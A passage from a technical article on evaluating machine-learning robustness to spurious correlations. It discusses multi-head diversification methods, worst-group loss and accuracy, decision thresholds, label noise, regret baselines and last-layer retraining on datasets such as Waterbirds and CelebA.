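The matching step is necessary because training doesn't determine which head learns which feature. Suppose one head has learned the expression perfectly and the other the caption. If an evaluator matched them the wrong way round, both would score 50% on a balanced set. If the evaluator scored both on expression alone, they would score 100% and 50%, and the second head would appear to have failed even though it reads captions perfectly.

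In their own objective, Daniels and colleagues add up the heads' errors instead of taking the largest. The two rules can select different matchings. Suppose head A gets 100% on the caption and 50% on the expression, while head B gets 90% and 45%. Matching A to the caption and B to the expression gives a mean of 72.5% and a worst head of 45%. The reverse gives a mean of 70% and a worst head of 50%. The sum therefore selects the first matching, and the worst-head rule selects the second. Both heads mostly follow the caption, so the pair doesn't score well under either rule.

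The mix of examples in the validation set matters much more. Two heads that both follow the easy feature score 100% on it and $1-r$ on the other feature, where $r$ is the mix rate of the validation set. At the 5% mix rate of the Waterbirds training set, their worst-head accuracy would be 95%, although neither head has learned to recognize the bird. On a balanced set, it would be 50%.

### The HappyFaces rule

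Aligned AI scores methods on HappyFaces in two ways. The first score is the lowest mix rate in the unlabelled data at which worst-head accuracy exceeds 90%, meaning that the expression classifier and the caption classifier each get more than 90% of the test images right. The second is the average performance over mix rates from 0% to 30%, scaled so that a perfect method gets 1. Low mix rates are harder because the unlabelled images contain few conflicts, and none at 0%.

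When the company published the benchmark in 2022, it compared DivDis with two versions of its own method, which was then unpublished. The best performance at a mix rate of 10% was 0.925, which passes the 90% rule, and the best average over the whole range was 0.903.

The company disregards performance below 0.75, which it attributes to mostly random behaviour. A short calculation shows why 75% is a natural dividing line on a balanced test set. Suppose both heads are copies of the same classifier. On an aligned image, its answer is right about both features or wrong about both. On a conflicting image, it is right about exactly one. Its two accuracies therefore satisfy

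$$\text{Acc}_1 + \text{Acc}_2 \le 2(1-r) + r = 2 - r$$

so the lower one can't exceed $1 - r/2$. With four equal cells, $r$ is 0.5 and the limit is 75%. A higher worst-head accuracy is possible only if the heads have learned different rules. On a validation set with a mix rate of 5%, the limit would be 97.5%, and a threshold of 90% would prove very little.

A high score doesn't require a disagreement term, though. A commenter on Aligned AI's post suggested sorting the unlabelled images into four clusters and using the labelled data to identify the two aligned ones. The two ways of labelling the remaining clusters then give the two classifiers. The commenter expected this to do worse than more specialized methods, because the clustering step ignores information in the labels.

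### Disagreement without learning

In this example, the validation set has 400 HappyFaces images, 100 for each combination of expression and caption, and every head again assigns probability 0.99 to its answer. The pairs of heads below are made up, and each pair's scores use the best matching.

| Pair of heads | Images on which they disagree | Caption accuracy | Expression accuracy | Mean | Worst head | Worst-head loss |
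|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption; expression | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.01 |
| Caption; caption | 0% | 100% | 50% | 75% | 50% | 2.31 |
| Caption; opposite of caption | 100% | 100% | 50% | 75% | 50% | 2.31 |
| "Happy" if both features are; "happy" if either is | 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 1.16 |

The last three pairs have the same mean accuracy. In two of them, one head is perfect and the other fails, a failure that is visible in worst-head accuracy but not in the mean.

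The second and third pairs also have the same worst-head accuracy, even though one pair never disagrees and the other always does. The head that contradicts the caption gets the expression right on all 200 conflicting images and wrong on all 200 aligned ones, without having learned anything about faces. An evaluator who looked only at how often the heads disagree would rank this pair above the perfect pair.

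The fourth pair is harder to catch because both heads fit the training labels and disagree on exactly the conflicting images, even though neither has separated the two features. The version of ACE described above penalizes this pair because the second pattern of disagreement never appears. But for datasets with uneven groups, Daniels and colleagues use another version, which selects the most likely disagreements without requiring both patterns. That version would give this pair a disagreement loss close to zero.

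Real heads can also disagree for reasons unrelated to either feature. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that D-BAT fails when telling the training data from the unlabelled data is easier than learning a second feature. If the unlabelled images came from a different camera, for example, the second network could match the first network's predictions on images from the original camera and give different predictions on images from the new one. Daniels and colleagues list a similar limitation for ACE.

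A related failure appears in ordinary ensembles, which average the answers of several models. Jeffares, Liu and colleagues, in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, studied ensembles in which all the members train together to reduce the loss of their average. If $f_j$ is a member's prediction, $\bar f$ the average of $M$ members and $y$ the correct value, then for squared error

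$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_j (f_j-\bar f)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j (f_j-y)^2 - (\bar f-y)^2$$

The left side measures diversity. Two members that both predict 5 have a diversity of 0. If one moves to 2 and the other to 8, diversity rises to 9 but the average stays at 5, so the ensemble's prediction hasn't improved. Jeffares and colleagues found that jointly trained members shift their predictions this way, and that the apparent diversity doesn't carry over to new data. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, five small networks reached 68.1% accuracy when trained separately and 62.7% when trained jointly. The result shows that training can raise a measure of diversity without improving what the models have learned. It isn't direct evidence about DivDis or D-BAT, because these ensembles have no unlabelled data and no second feature to find.

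### Both features on Waterbirds

Daniels and colleagues tested the methods on the original Waterbirds, giving both heads only bird labels. The 240 conflicting training images therefore raise the loss of any head that classifies by background. The table shows average test accuracy for each feature, in percent, with the variation between runs. The last column is worst-group accuracy for the bird.

| Method | Bird | Background | Lower of the two | Worst group (bird) |
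|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.7 ± 1.1 | 90.7 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |
| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 72.9 ± 1.3 | 72.9 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
| ACE 0.1 | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 74.0 ± 3.6 | 74.0 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4 | 68.7 ± 1.5 | 60.2 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |
| ERM (one output) | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 63.1 ± 2.9 | 63.1 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |

On the bird alone, ACE 0.5 and DivDis differ by less than two points, which is within the variation between runs, so someone who needed only a bird classifier would have little reason to prefer either method. The scores of their worse heads differ by almost 18 points, so someone who wanted both features would clearly choose ACE 0.5.

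On this balanced test set, a single classifier's accuracies on bird and background can add up to at most 150%, so it cannot exceed 75% on both. ERM's add up to 147.8%, close to this maximum. DivDis reaches 163.9%, so its heads do follow different rules, even though its background head is weak. Only ACE 0.5 gets both features above 75%.

The "lower of the two" column can slightly overstate worst-head accuracy, because it averages each head's accuracy over several runs and then takes the lower average. If the bird head were worse in some runs and the background head in others, taking the worst head in each run and then averaging would give a lower figure. This matters most for D-BAT, whose bird accuracy varied by 19 points.

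Even the worst head can score well on average and still do badly on its worst group. The bird head of ACE 0.5 classifies 92.8% of the test images correctly but only 70.9% of its worst group. An evaluator can combine the two scores by replacing each head's average loss with its worst-group loss before choosing the matching. Daniels and colleagues don't report worst-group accuracy for the background, so readers can't do this with their figures.

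In a second experiment, they gave one head bird labels and the other background labels. Background accuracy rose to 92.4% for DivDis and 94.8% for ACE 0.5. DivDis gained almost 20 points, so the network could represent the background well enough, but the bird labels and disagreement term had failed to produce a good head for it. ACE 0.5 had come within about four points of its labelled result without any background labels. D-BAT's bird accuracy rose from 60.2% to 89.6%, probably because its first network had learned the background more cleanly and the second could then disagree with it more usefully.

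### Best-head scoring

Most published results for these methods describe the best head. In the last step of DivDis, a person labels a few of the target images on which the heads disagree most and keeps the head with the highest accuracy on them. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels by default, and their 82.4% on Waterbirds-CC is for the selected head. Pagliardini and colleagues report whichever of D-BAT's two networks has the higher validation accuracy. In one of their datasets, each image joins a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck, and in training each digit always appears with the same type of vehicle. The better network got 73.3% of vehicles right, compared with 50.0% for ordinary training.

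Best-head accuracy is the right score for someone who wants one particular feature and can label a few examples. A model with one perfect expression head and one useless head would serve that person well, although its worst-head accuracy would be only 50%. Worst-head scoring suits a developer who doesn't yet know which feature the task needs, or who needs a classifier for each. Best-head accuracy on any feature is also an upper limit on worst-head accuracy, since no matching of heads to features can give a feature a better head than its best one.

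Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested the robustness of DivDis and D-BAT with a generous form of best-head scoring. They assumed an oracle that always picks the best head, so any failure had to come from the heads. Their first finding was that success depends on the share of unlabelled examples that are conflicting. In a simple two-dimensional task where the first classifier follows the spurious feature, they proved that D-BAT's second classifier is the true one if all the unlabelled examples are conflicting. If only half are, it is the exact opposite of the first, as in the table of disagreement terms. A version of DivDis that trains its classifiers in sequence succeeds when half the examples are conflicting and fails when all are.

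On the images of digits and vehicles, accuracy fell by up to 30 points as the mix rate moved away from each method's best value. Adjusting the weight of the disagreement term for each mix rate didn't solve the problem. The effect was much smaller on CelebA-CC, the version of the celebrity photographs with complete correlation, as these average accuracies show:

| Mix rate of the unlabelled data | D-BAT | DivDis, trained in sequence |
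|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method still did best where the theory predicts, but accuracy differed by less than two points between mix rates of 0.5 and 1. The large drop came when the unlabelled data had no conflicting examples, a case where no disagreement method could be expected to work.

The choice of network mattered too. Using the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining instead of the best lowered scores by 10 to 20 points on Waterbirds-CC and on Office-Home, a dataset of household and office objects. The best choice also depended on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues kept the training images the same and changed the unlabelled set. With one set, D-BAT reached 89.2% with a simple fully connected network and 56.7% with ResNet18, a standard image network. With another, the simple network reached 55.4%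 and ResNet18 reached 77.0%. A poor score may therefore reflect a bad combination of method, network and data, even if the feature could be learned with another combination.

Adding heads didn't help. With the second-best network on Waterbirds-CC and two to five heads, D-BAT's best head stayed at 57.1% worst-group accuracy and DivDis's between 48.4% and 51.7%. Benoit and colleagues also proved that a large, diverse set of heads can be useless. For a set of $N$ new images, there can be $2N-1$ classifiers such that any two agree on at most half of the images and none is right on more than half.

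The four types of HappyFaces image are a small example with $N = 4$, where the expression is the correct answer. The seven classifiers are the caption, "happy" when caption and expression match, always "happy", the opposites of those three, and the opposite of the expression. None is right on more than two of the four types. Some would mislabel aligned training images, but the proof concerns new images, and a sufficiently flexible network could fit the training set and still label new images in any way. So success depends on the network's tendency to learn meaningful features.

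### What matching on test labels gives away

Daniels and colleagues use the test labels to match heads to features in their comparison across mix rates, and apparently in the Waterbirds table as well. Apart from this matching, they tune ACE without any labels from the target data.

For two good heads this reveals very little, because there are only two possible matchings and one labelled conflicting image, such as the photograph of a cow in the desert, can decide between them. Lee and colleagues found that one well-chosen label was enough to identify the better head on images of digits and vehicles. They needed more labels when they chose images at random, because many of those images were aligned and didn't help them choose between the heads.

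The advantage grows with the number of heads and shrinks with the number of conflicting examples. Suppose a model has 64 heads whose predictions on conflicting images are independent and random, and the test set contains only four such images. The chance that at least one head classifies the expression correctly in all four is $1-(15/16)^{64}$, or about 98%. An evaluator who picked that head and measured its accuracy on the same four images would report 100%, even though its predictions were random. The simplest protection is to choose the matching on one part of the labelled data and compute the loss on another.

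Even this score depends on somebody knowing which head is which. The 90.7% for ACE 0.5 means the model contains a good classifier for the bird and a good one for the background, but a user with no labelled conflicting images would still have to choose between them. Lee and colleagues offer one way to choose without target labels. For an ordinary training image of a digit and a vehicle, they made heat maps of the regions that influence each head. Both heads gave the same answer, but one relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, so a person who knew the task was about vehicles could pick the right head from that one image.

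## Loss, accuracy and groups that are hard for other reasons

A model can get a poor worst-group score without relying on the easy feature. A few very confident mistakes are enough to raise the loss, and a badly placed decision threshold can lower the accuracy of a model that separates the classes well. Unreliable labels in one group make both numbers worse.

### Confident mistakes

Cross-entropy loss has no upper limit. When a model gives the correct class a probability of one in a million, the loss on that example is 13.8, as much as the combined loss on about 1,400 examples where the probability is 0.99. Suppose an evaluator tests two models on a conflicting group of 50 examples:

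| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 48, correct class at 0.99 | 2, correct class at 0.000001 | 96% | 0.56 |
| Model B | 40, correct class at 0.8 | 10, correct class at 0.4 | 80% | 0.36 |

Model A makes a fifth as many mistakes as model B but has the higher loss, and two mistakes account for 98% of that loss. In an aligned group of 950 examples, the same two mistakes would add only 0.03 to the loss. An evaluator can limit their effect by treating every probability below 0.01 as 0.01. Model A's loss then falls to 0.19, below model B's, so anyone who does this needs to report the cutoff.

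Ordinary training tends to produce such mistakes. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the training loss further by enlarging its logits, the raw class scores that it converts into probabilities. Every answer becomes more confident, including the wrong ones. In this example, a two-class model is right on 90% of a group and equally confident in every answer:

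| Logits multiplied by | Confidence | Loss when right | Loss when wrong | Group loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.105 | 2.30 | 0.325 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.012 | 4.41 | 0.452 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 6.59 | 0.661 | 90% |

The group loss doubles while the accuracy stays the same. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, its test loss also rose, while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, separated the test loss of a similar network into the loss on correctly classified images and the loss on misclassified ones. The rise came entirely from the misclassified images. The loss on correctly classified images kept falling, as in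 the table.

*Learning from few examples* (2022) reports that validation loss rose on all three databases for networks trained to predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina. The networks produced a small number of confident wrong answers as training progressed. The rise disappeared when the researchers replaced cross-entropy with a loss that treats the two sides of the 0.5 threshold more evenly.

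A language model's loss on the correct answer can rise even as the model favors that answer more strongly over the other options. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports results for a conventional language model with a billion parameters, trained for 64 passes over the same text. Its loss on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions eventually rose, but its loss on the wrong answers rose faster. If the two losses go from 2.0 and 2.5 to 3.0 and 4.0, for example, the model still picks the correct answer, and by a wider margin. This can't happen in a two-class classifier, whose two probabilities sum to 1, but a language model can shift probability to text that isn't among the options. Rescaling the options' probabilities to sum to 1 removes the effect, so that the loss on the correct answer in the example falls from 0.47 to 0.31.

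Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, divides all logits by one number fitted on validation data, which leaves every answer and therefore the accuracy unchanged. But because that number is fitted to the average loss, it mostly suits the majority groups. Model S, which followed the easy feature, still had a worst-group loss of 3.00 after scaling matched its confidence to its overall accuracy.

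### The decision threshold

Accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold a model's probability falls. A two-class model normally predicts "blond" when it gives that class a probability above 0.5, so a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the prediction, but a rise from 0.51 to 0.99 does not. The two made-up models below give every member of a group the same probability. The first uses hair colour but gives lower probabilities to men, and the second uses only gender.

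| | Hair model: probability of "blond" | Gender model: probability of "blond" |
|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Blond men | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Women, not blond | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Men, not blond | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Worst-group accuracy, threshold 0.5** | 0% | 0% |
| **Worst-group accuracy, threshold 0.3** | 100% | 0% |
| **Worst-group loss** | 0.92 | 3.00 |

At the usual threshold, both models get every blond man wrong. Lowering it to 0.3 makes the hair model classify everyone correctly, but no threshold can separate blond from non-blond men in the gender model, which gives them the same score. The worst-group loss distinguishes the two models without changing the threshold.

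### Rescaling the class scores

Real classifiers can gain almost as much. Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, leave the network unchanged, multiply each class's score by its own factor and pick the class with the highest result. With two classes, multiplying the "blond" probability by $s$ moves the threshold from 0.5 to $1/(1+s)$, so a factor of 4 gives a threshold of 0.2. They try a wide range of factors on a validation set with group labels, keep the one that gives the highest worst-group accuracy and apply it to the test set.

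These are their worst-group accuracies on CelebA:

| Training method | Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 34.5% | 82.8% |
| Class reweighting | 70.6% | 82.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.1% | 82.9% |
| Group DRO | 88.4% | 89.7% |

Just Train Twice is 41 points ahead of ERM before scaling and level with it afterwards, so most of its advantage on this dataset could have come from moving the threshold. Class reweighting, which gives examples of the rarer class more weight in training, also ends up level with ERM. Group DRO keeps a lead of about seven points, which moving a single threshold can't explain.

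Raising worst-group accuracy this way lowers average accuracy. In a supplementary table that lists both accuracies for the same scaling factor, ERM's worst-group accuracy is 82.1%, and its average accuracy has dropped from 95.5% to 92.2%. CelebA's test set has 19,962 images, 180 of them of blond men. With the scaling, ERM classifies at least 86 more of these men correctly but makes about 660 more mistakes overall. The new mistakes are people wrongly classified as blond, which helps explain the trade-off with precision that Yang and colleagues found.

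Scaling helped much less on Waterbirds, where ERM's worst-group accuracy rose from 76.3% to 81.6% with no loss of average accuracy. The difference is probably due to which groups are weak. In CelebA, the model fails mainly on blond men, and both non-blond groups can lose some accuracy without becoming the worst group. In Waterbirds, the two weak groups are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, and a lower threshold for "waterbird" helps the first but hurts the second.

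A separate threshold for each background avoids that conflict. *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation*, by Menon, Rawat and Kumar, proposed such thresholds earlier and found that corrections after training could compete with changes to the training itself. Using these thresholds requires knowing the background of each new image, so Seo and Han train a second classifier to estimate it. With this addition, ERM reached 89.3% on Waterbirds and 88.5% on CelebA, about the same as Group DRO without scaling (88.0% and 88.4%).

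Since any single threshold gives only one point on the trade-off, Seo and Han propose a measure called robust coverage. For each minimum level $c$ of average accuracy, it takes the best worst-group accuracy that any scaling factor $s$ can reach, and then averages over all levels:

$$\text{Coverage} = \int_0^1 \max_s\big\{\text{Acc}_{\text{worst}}(s) : \text{Acc}_{\text{avg}}(s) \ge c\big\}\,dc$$

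On CelebA, this measure gives 83.0% for ordinary training (ERM), 77.3% for Just Train Twice and 87.3% for Group DRO. Just Train Twice scores lower than ERM because its average accuracy is lower.

These figures are somewhat optimistic. Coverage can't exceed the highest worst-group accuracy multiplied by the highest average accuracy. For ERM with factors chosen on validation data, that product is 82.8% × 95.8%, or 79.3%. The reported coverage of 83.0% must therefore rely on factors that do better on the test set than the ones a developer would have chosen.

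Seo and Han acknowledge that scaling creates no new features. They suspect that some training methods for group robustness don't either, and mainly adjust predictions. Yang and colleagues' results support this for datasets dominated by spurious correlations. Balancing the data for the final classifier raised worst-group accuracy on these datasets by 8.1 points on average, while balancing it for the rest of the network lowered accuracy by 0.3. If accuracy on a conflicting group rises sharply after scaling, without a collapse elsewhere, the target feature was already affecting the scores, so the original accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model had learned it.

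### Groups with unreliable labels

Suppose a model classifies X-rays from two hospitals, each of which counts as a group. Hospital A recorded the wrong diagnosis for a random 20% of its images, and hospital B made no errors. Even a model that recognizes the disease perfectly can't tell which labels are wrong. Guo and colleagues cite the standard result that expected cross-entropy is lowest when a model's probabilities match the true ones. For hospital A, the best choice is therefore to give the recognizable diagnosis a probability of 0.8:

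$$-0.8\ln 0.8 - 0.2\ln 0.2 \approx 0.50$$

In a binary task where 20% of the recorded labels are flipped at random, no model can achieve an expected loss below about 0.50 nats on new data (nats are the units of loss with natural logarithms). This minimum is the irreducible loss, and a model reaches it by assigning probability 0.8 to the true label. Assigning 0.99 instead raises the loss to 0.93. Accuracy is also limited, since a perfect model disagrees with 20% of the recorded labels and scores 80%.

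Now compare two models:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Worst-group loss | Worst loss above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible loss | 0.50 | 0 | | |
| Model 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model 2 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Model 1 does as well as possible at hospital A but relies on a shortcut that often fails at hospital B. It still ranks better on worst-group loss, which doesn't reveal this failure. Even if someone corrected the shortcut and reduced the loss at hospital B to zero, model 1's worst-group loss would remain 0.50.

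Labelling errors have a different effect when the recorded label is part of the group definition, as in Waterbirds. A landbird on land mislabelled as a waterbird counts as a waterbird on land, so errors in the largest group end up in the smallest. If annotators mislabelled 1% of the 898 landbirds on land in the more skewed Waterbirds validation set, about 9 would join the 13 real waterbirds on land. A perfect bird classifier would be marked correct on only 13 of those 22 images, or 59%, and would look as if it relied on the background. With the same error rate in the standard validation set, it would still score about 97% on this group.

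High loss alone can't separate mislabelled examples from genuine minority examples. The first stage of Just Train Twice looks for training images that the model misclassifies. In one Waterbirds experiment in *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Kaya and colleagues, 2024), this stage flagged 94.6% of the waterbirds on land and 98.5% of the deliberately mislabelled images.

### Subtracting what is achievable

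The last column of the hospital table subtracts each group's lowest possible loss before taking the maximum. This difference is called excess loss or regret. If $L_g(f)$ is the loss of model $f$ on group $g$, the worst-group regret is

$$R_{\text{worst}}(f) = \max_g\Big[L_g(f) - \min_{f'} L_g(f')\Big]$$

The minimum is over the models the developer could have trained, and a different model can achieve it for each group. This minimum may be higher than the irreducible loss if those models are too simple to represent the group well.

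Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, prove with a very small example that minimizing the worst loss can leave a large regret. The task is to estimate an average under squared error. In the first group every value is 0.1. In the second, half the values are 0 and half are 1. Only two estimates are available, 0.3 and 0.6:

| Estimate | Loss, first group | Loss, second group | Worst loss | Worst regret |
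|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Suppose a model must give a single estimate for two groups whose true averages are 0.1 and 0.5. Minimising the worst-group loss gives 0.5, because the second group is so noisy that its loss is at least 0.25 for any estimate. Minimising the worst-group regret, where regret is a group's loss above its own minimum, gives 0.3, which is equally close to both averages.

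Regret can also select the worse model. Agarwal and Zhang give a second example, shown here with their small constant set to 0.01:

| Model | Loss, first group | Loss, second group | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Selecting by regret favors model 2, although model 3 is almost as good on the first group and far better on the second. This happens because the first group's baseline comes from model 1, which is useless on the second group. A baseline that no shared model can approach distorts the comparison, even though nothing is wrong with the labels.

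### Estimating the baseline

The best achievable loss is rarely known. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) estimates it for each topic in a body of text by fitting a bigram model, which predicts each word from the previous one, and subtracts the bigram model's loss from the language model's. Without this subtraction, a method that trains on the topics with the highest loss would concentrate on news over restaurant reviews, because news is harder to predict, even when the model can't improve there.

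A bigram model is much too crude to reach the lowest possible loss, but this causes problems only when its error varies between topics. If it overestimates the minimum by 1 nat for every topic, all the differences shrink by 1 nat and their order stays the same. Oren and colleagues trained on a mix of reviews and newswire and tested on reviews alone. Without the baseline, performance on reviews got worse as their share of the training text shrank, because training focused almost entirely on news.

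Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, treat the baseline as a choice that developers should make openly. They replace each group's loss $C_P(w)$ with $C_P(w) - r_P$, where $w$ is the model's parameters and $r_P$ is a calibration constant for group $P$. Equal constants give ordinary worst-group loss. Setting each constant to the best loss achievable on that group alone gives regret. To estimate that best loss when data is limited, they suggest training on the group together with the other groups, giving the other groups a reduced weight tuned for the best validation performance on the group.

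The estimate can still fail for groups with little data, where it matters most. Suppose hospital B had only a few images, and a model trained for it reached a loss of 0.35 when 0 was possible. Model 1's apparent regret there would be only 0.05, which would again hide its shortcut.

The recipe also fails for the standard Waterbirds groups, because every image in a group has the same label. A model that always answers "waterbird" has zero loss on waterbirds on land. The baseline is likewise zero for the other three groups, so regret equals loss. A more informative baseline would be the group losses of a reference model trained on data in which bird and background are unrelated.

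Słowik and Bottou conclude that no choice of constants is right for every problem. They prove that any model that locally minimizes some weighted average of the group losses is also a local solution of the calibrated problem if the constants equal its own group losses. A developer could therefore make almost any trained model look optimal by choosing the constants afterwards. Słowik and Bottou recommend first estimating the best performance for each group and checking whether it is acceptable. If bad cameras make one group's images hard to classify, a regret of zero doesn't help the people in those images, and the developer needs better data.

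### Choosing between the numbers

For a classifier with a fixed threshold, worst-group accuracy measures how often it is right on its worst group. Worst-group loss is more useful when someone will act on the probabilities, for example by sending uncertain X-rays to a doctor. To test whether a model has learned the target feature, an evaluator can use either the loss or the accuracy after retuning the threshold, and should subtract a baseline if some groups are noisier than others.

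The loss also limits the error rate. A wrong answer gives the correct class a probability of at most 0.5, so it has a loss of at least 0.69 nats. A worst-group loss of 0.10 therefore guarantees that no group in the validation set has an error rate above about 14%. A low error rate doesn't guarantee a low loss, because the loss on a single mistake has no upper limit.

Loss and accuracy together can narrow down the cause of a failure. The hair model and model S both have 0% accuracy on their worst group, but the hair model's loss of 0.92 there suggests answers just on the wrong side of the threshold, while model S's loss of 4.61 suggests confident reliance on the wrong feature. Model A, with 96% accuracy and a loss of 0.56, has a few extreme mistakes that someone could inspect one by one. When both loss and accuracy are poor, relabelling a sample from the group can show whether the labels are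 at fault. Published comparisons of worst-group accuracy would be easier to interpret if researchers also reported the threshold and whether they used group labels to choose it.

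## From the score to the feature: what is encoded and what is used

When a classifier responds to two features in the same image, its answer depends on which has more influence. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a Waterbirds classifier's score for a class is roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The two made-up models below add the scores exactly. A positive score favours the correct label, and the model is right when the total is above zero.

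| | Score from bird | Score from background | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P, aligned image | +2 | +3 | +5 | Right |
| Model P, conflicting image | +2 | −3 | −1 | Wrong |
| Model Q, aligned image | +5 | +3 | +8 | Right |
| Model Q, conflicting image | +5 | −3 | +2 | Right |

P has a worst-group accuracy of 0%, yet the bird affects its output in every image, and it would always be right against a neutral background. Q has a worst-group accuracy of 100%, yet the background shifts its output exactly as much as it shifts P's. So worst-group accuracy can be low even when a network has learned the target feature, and high even when it still uses the easy one. Q's loss hints at its use of the background, since it is 0.13 on conflicting images and 0.0003 on aligned ones.

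### Retraining the last layer

The final layer of a network computes each class score as a weighted sum of the activations it receives. If those activations encode the bird and the layer merely gives it too little weight, new weights should be enough to repair the classifier. Kirichenko and colleagues call their version of this repair Deep Feature Reweighting. On Waterbirds it works as follows:

1. Train the whole network on the training set in the ordinary way, without group labels.
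2. Discard the final layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take every validation image in the smallest group, and equally many at random from each of the others. With 133 waterbirds on land, that makes 532 images.
4. Run these images through the frozen network and fit a logistic regression that predicts the bird from the activations. An $\ell_1$ penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, drives the weights of unhelpful activations to zero.
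5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for ten random subsets in all and average the weights.

These are the test accuracies before and after, in percent:

| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

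CivilComments contains online comments that a model has to classify as toxic or not, and its groups depend on whether a comment mentions, for example, women, Muslims or Black people.

The gain on Waterbirds is better evidence than the larger gain on CelebA. Seo and Han raised ordinary classifiers to 82.8% on CelebA just by rescaling the class scores, so a threshold shift could explain much of the 41-point rise. On Waterbirds, their rescaling added only about five points, compared with 18 from retraining.

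Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the original networks, with no retraining, on birds against a plain grey background. They varied how often bird and background matched in the training images:

| Training images | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Bird and background match in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Match in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Match in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
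| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network that had never seen a conflicting image recognized birds about as well as the others once the background was removed, so it behaves like model P.

A low worst-group score may not mean that a network learned a shortcut from its training data. In the bottom row, the network trained on grey backgrounds had no link between bird and background to learn, but its worst-group accuracy on ordinary images was about the same as that of the network trained on 95% matching images. Unfamiliar scenery, or associations left over from pretraining, can apparently lower worst-group accuracy as much as a shortcut in the training data.

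### How much comes from pretraining

All these Waterbirds networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, which contains many photographs of birds. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, measured how much this pretraining contributes. They took a standard pretrained ResNet-50 network and, without training its body on Waterbirds, fitted a new last layer on balanced validation images. It reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group. Training the body on Waterbirds before fitting the last layer raised this to 92.9%.

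Less than five points of the retrained score came from training the network's body on Waterbirds. With ConvNeXt Large, a bigger network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, the retrained score was 94.0% without that training and 94.3% with it. The larger ImageNet includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes, and Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be a primary benchmark for feature learning. A ResNet-50 that started from random weights did poorly on Waterbirds even after retraining.

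A high retrained score therefore shows that the network encodes the bird, but not that it learned to do so from training on this dataset. Evidence that it did requires a baseline, such as the same retraining applied to the network as it was before training. On the other datasets, which include satellite images and chest X-rays, training on the target data did improve the retrained score for every network tried.

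Izmailov and colleagues also applied the retraining to networks that had trained with Group DRO, which puts extra weight on the groups with the highest loss:

| Waterbirds, worst group | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 90.6% | 90.0% |

Group DRO and ERM differ by 22 points in worst-group accuracy before the last layer is retrained and by about one point afterwards. On all six datasets tested, no group robustness method beat ERM by more than one or two points once both had new last layers. Group DRO therefore mostly improves how the model weights features. Its worst-group accuracy still correctly describes how the finished model behaves, but the gap to ERM is weak evidence about which network encodes the bird better.

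Across 78 networks on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy after retraining rose almost linearly with average accuracy before retraining. The link between average and worst-group accuracy was much weaker before retraining, when many networks had a worst-group accuracy near 20% regardless of their average.

### What the retrained score depends on

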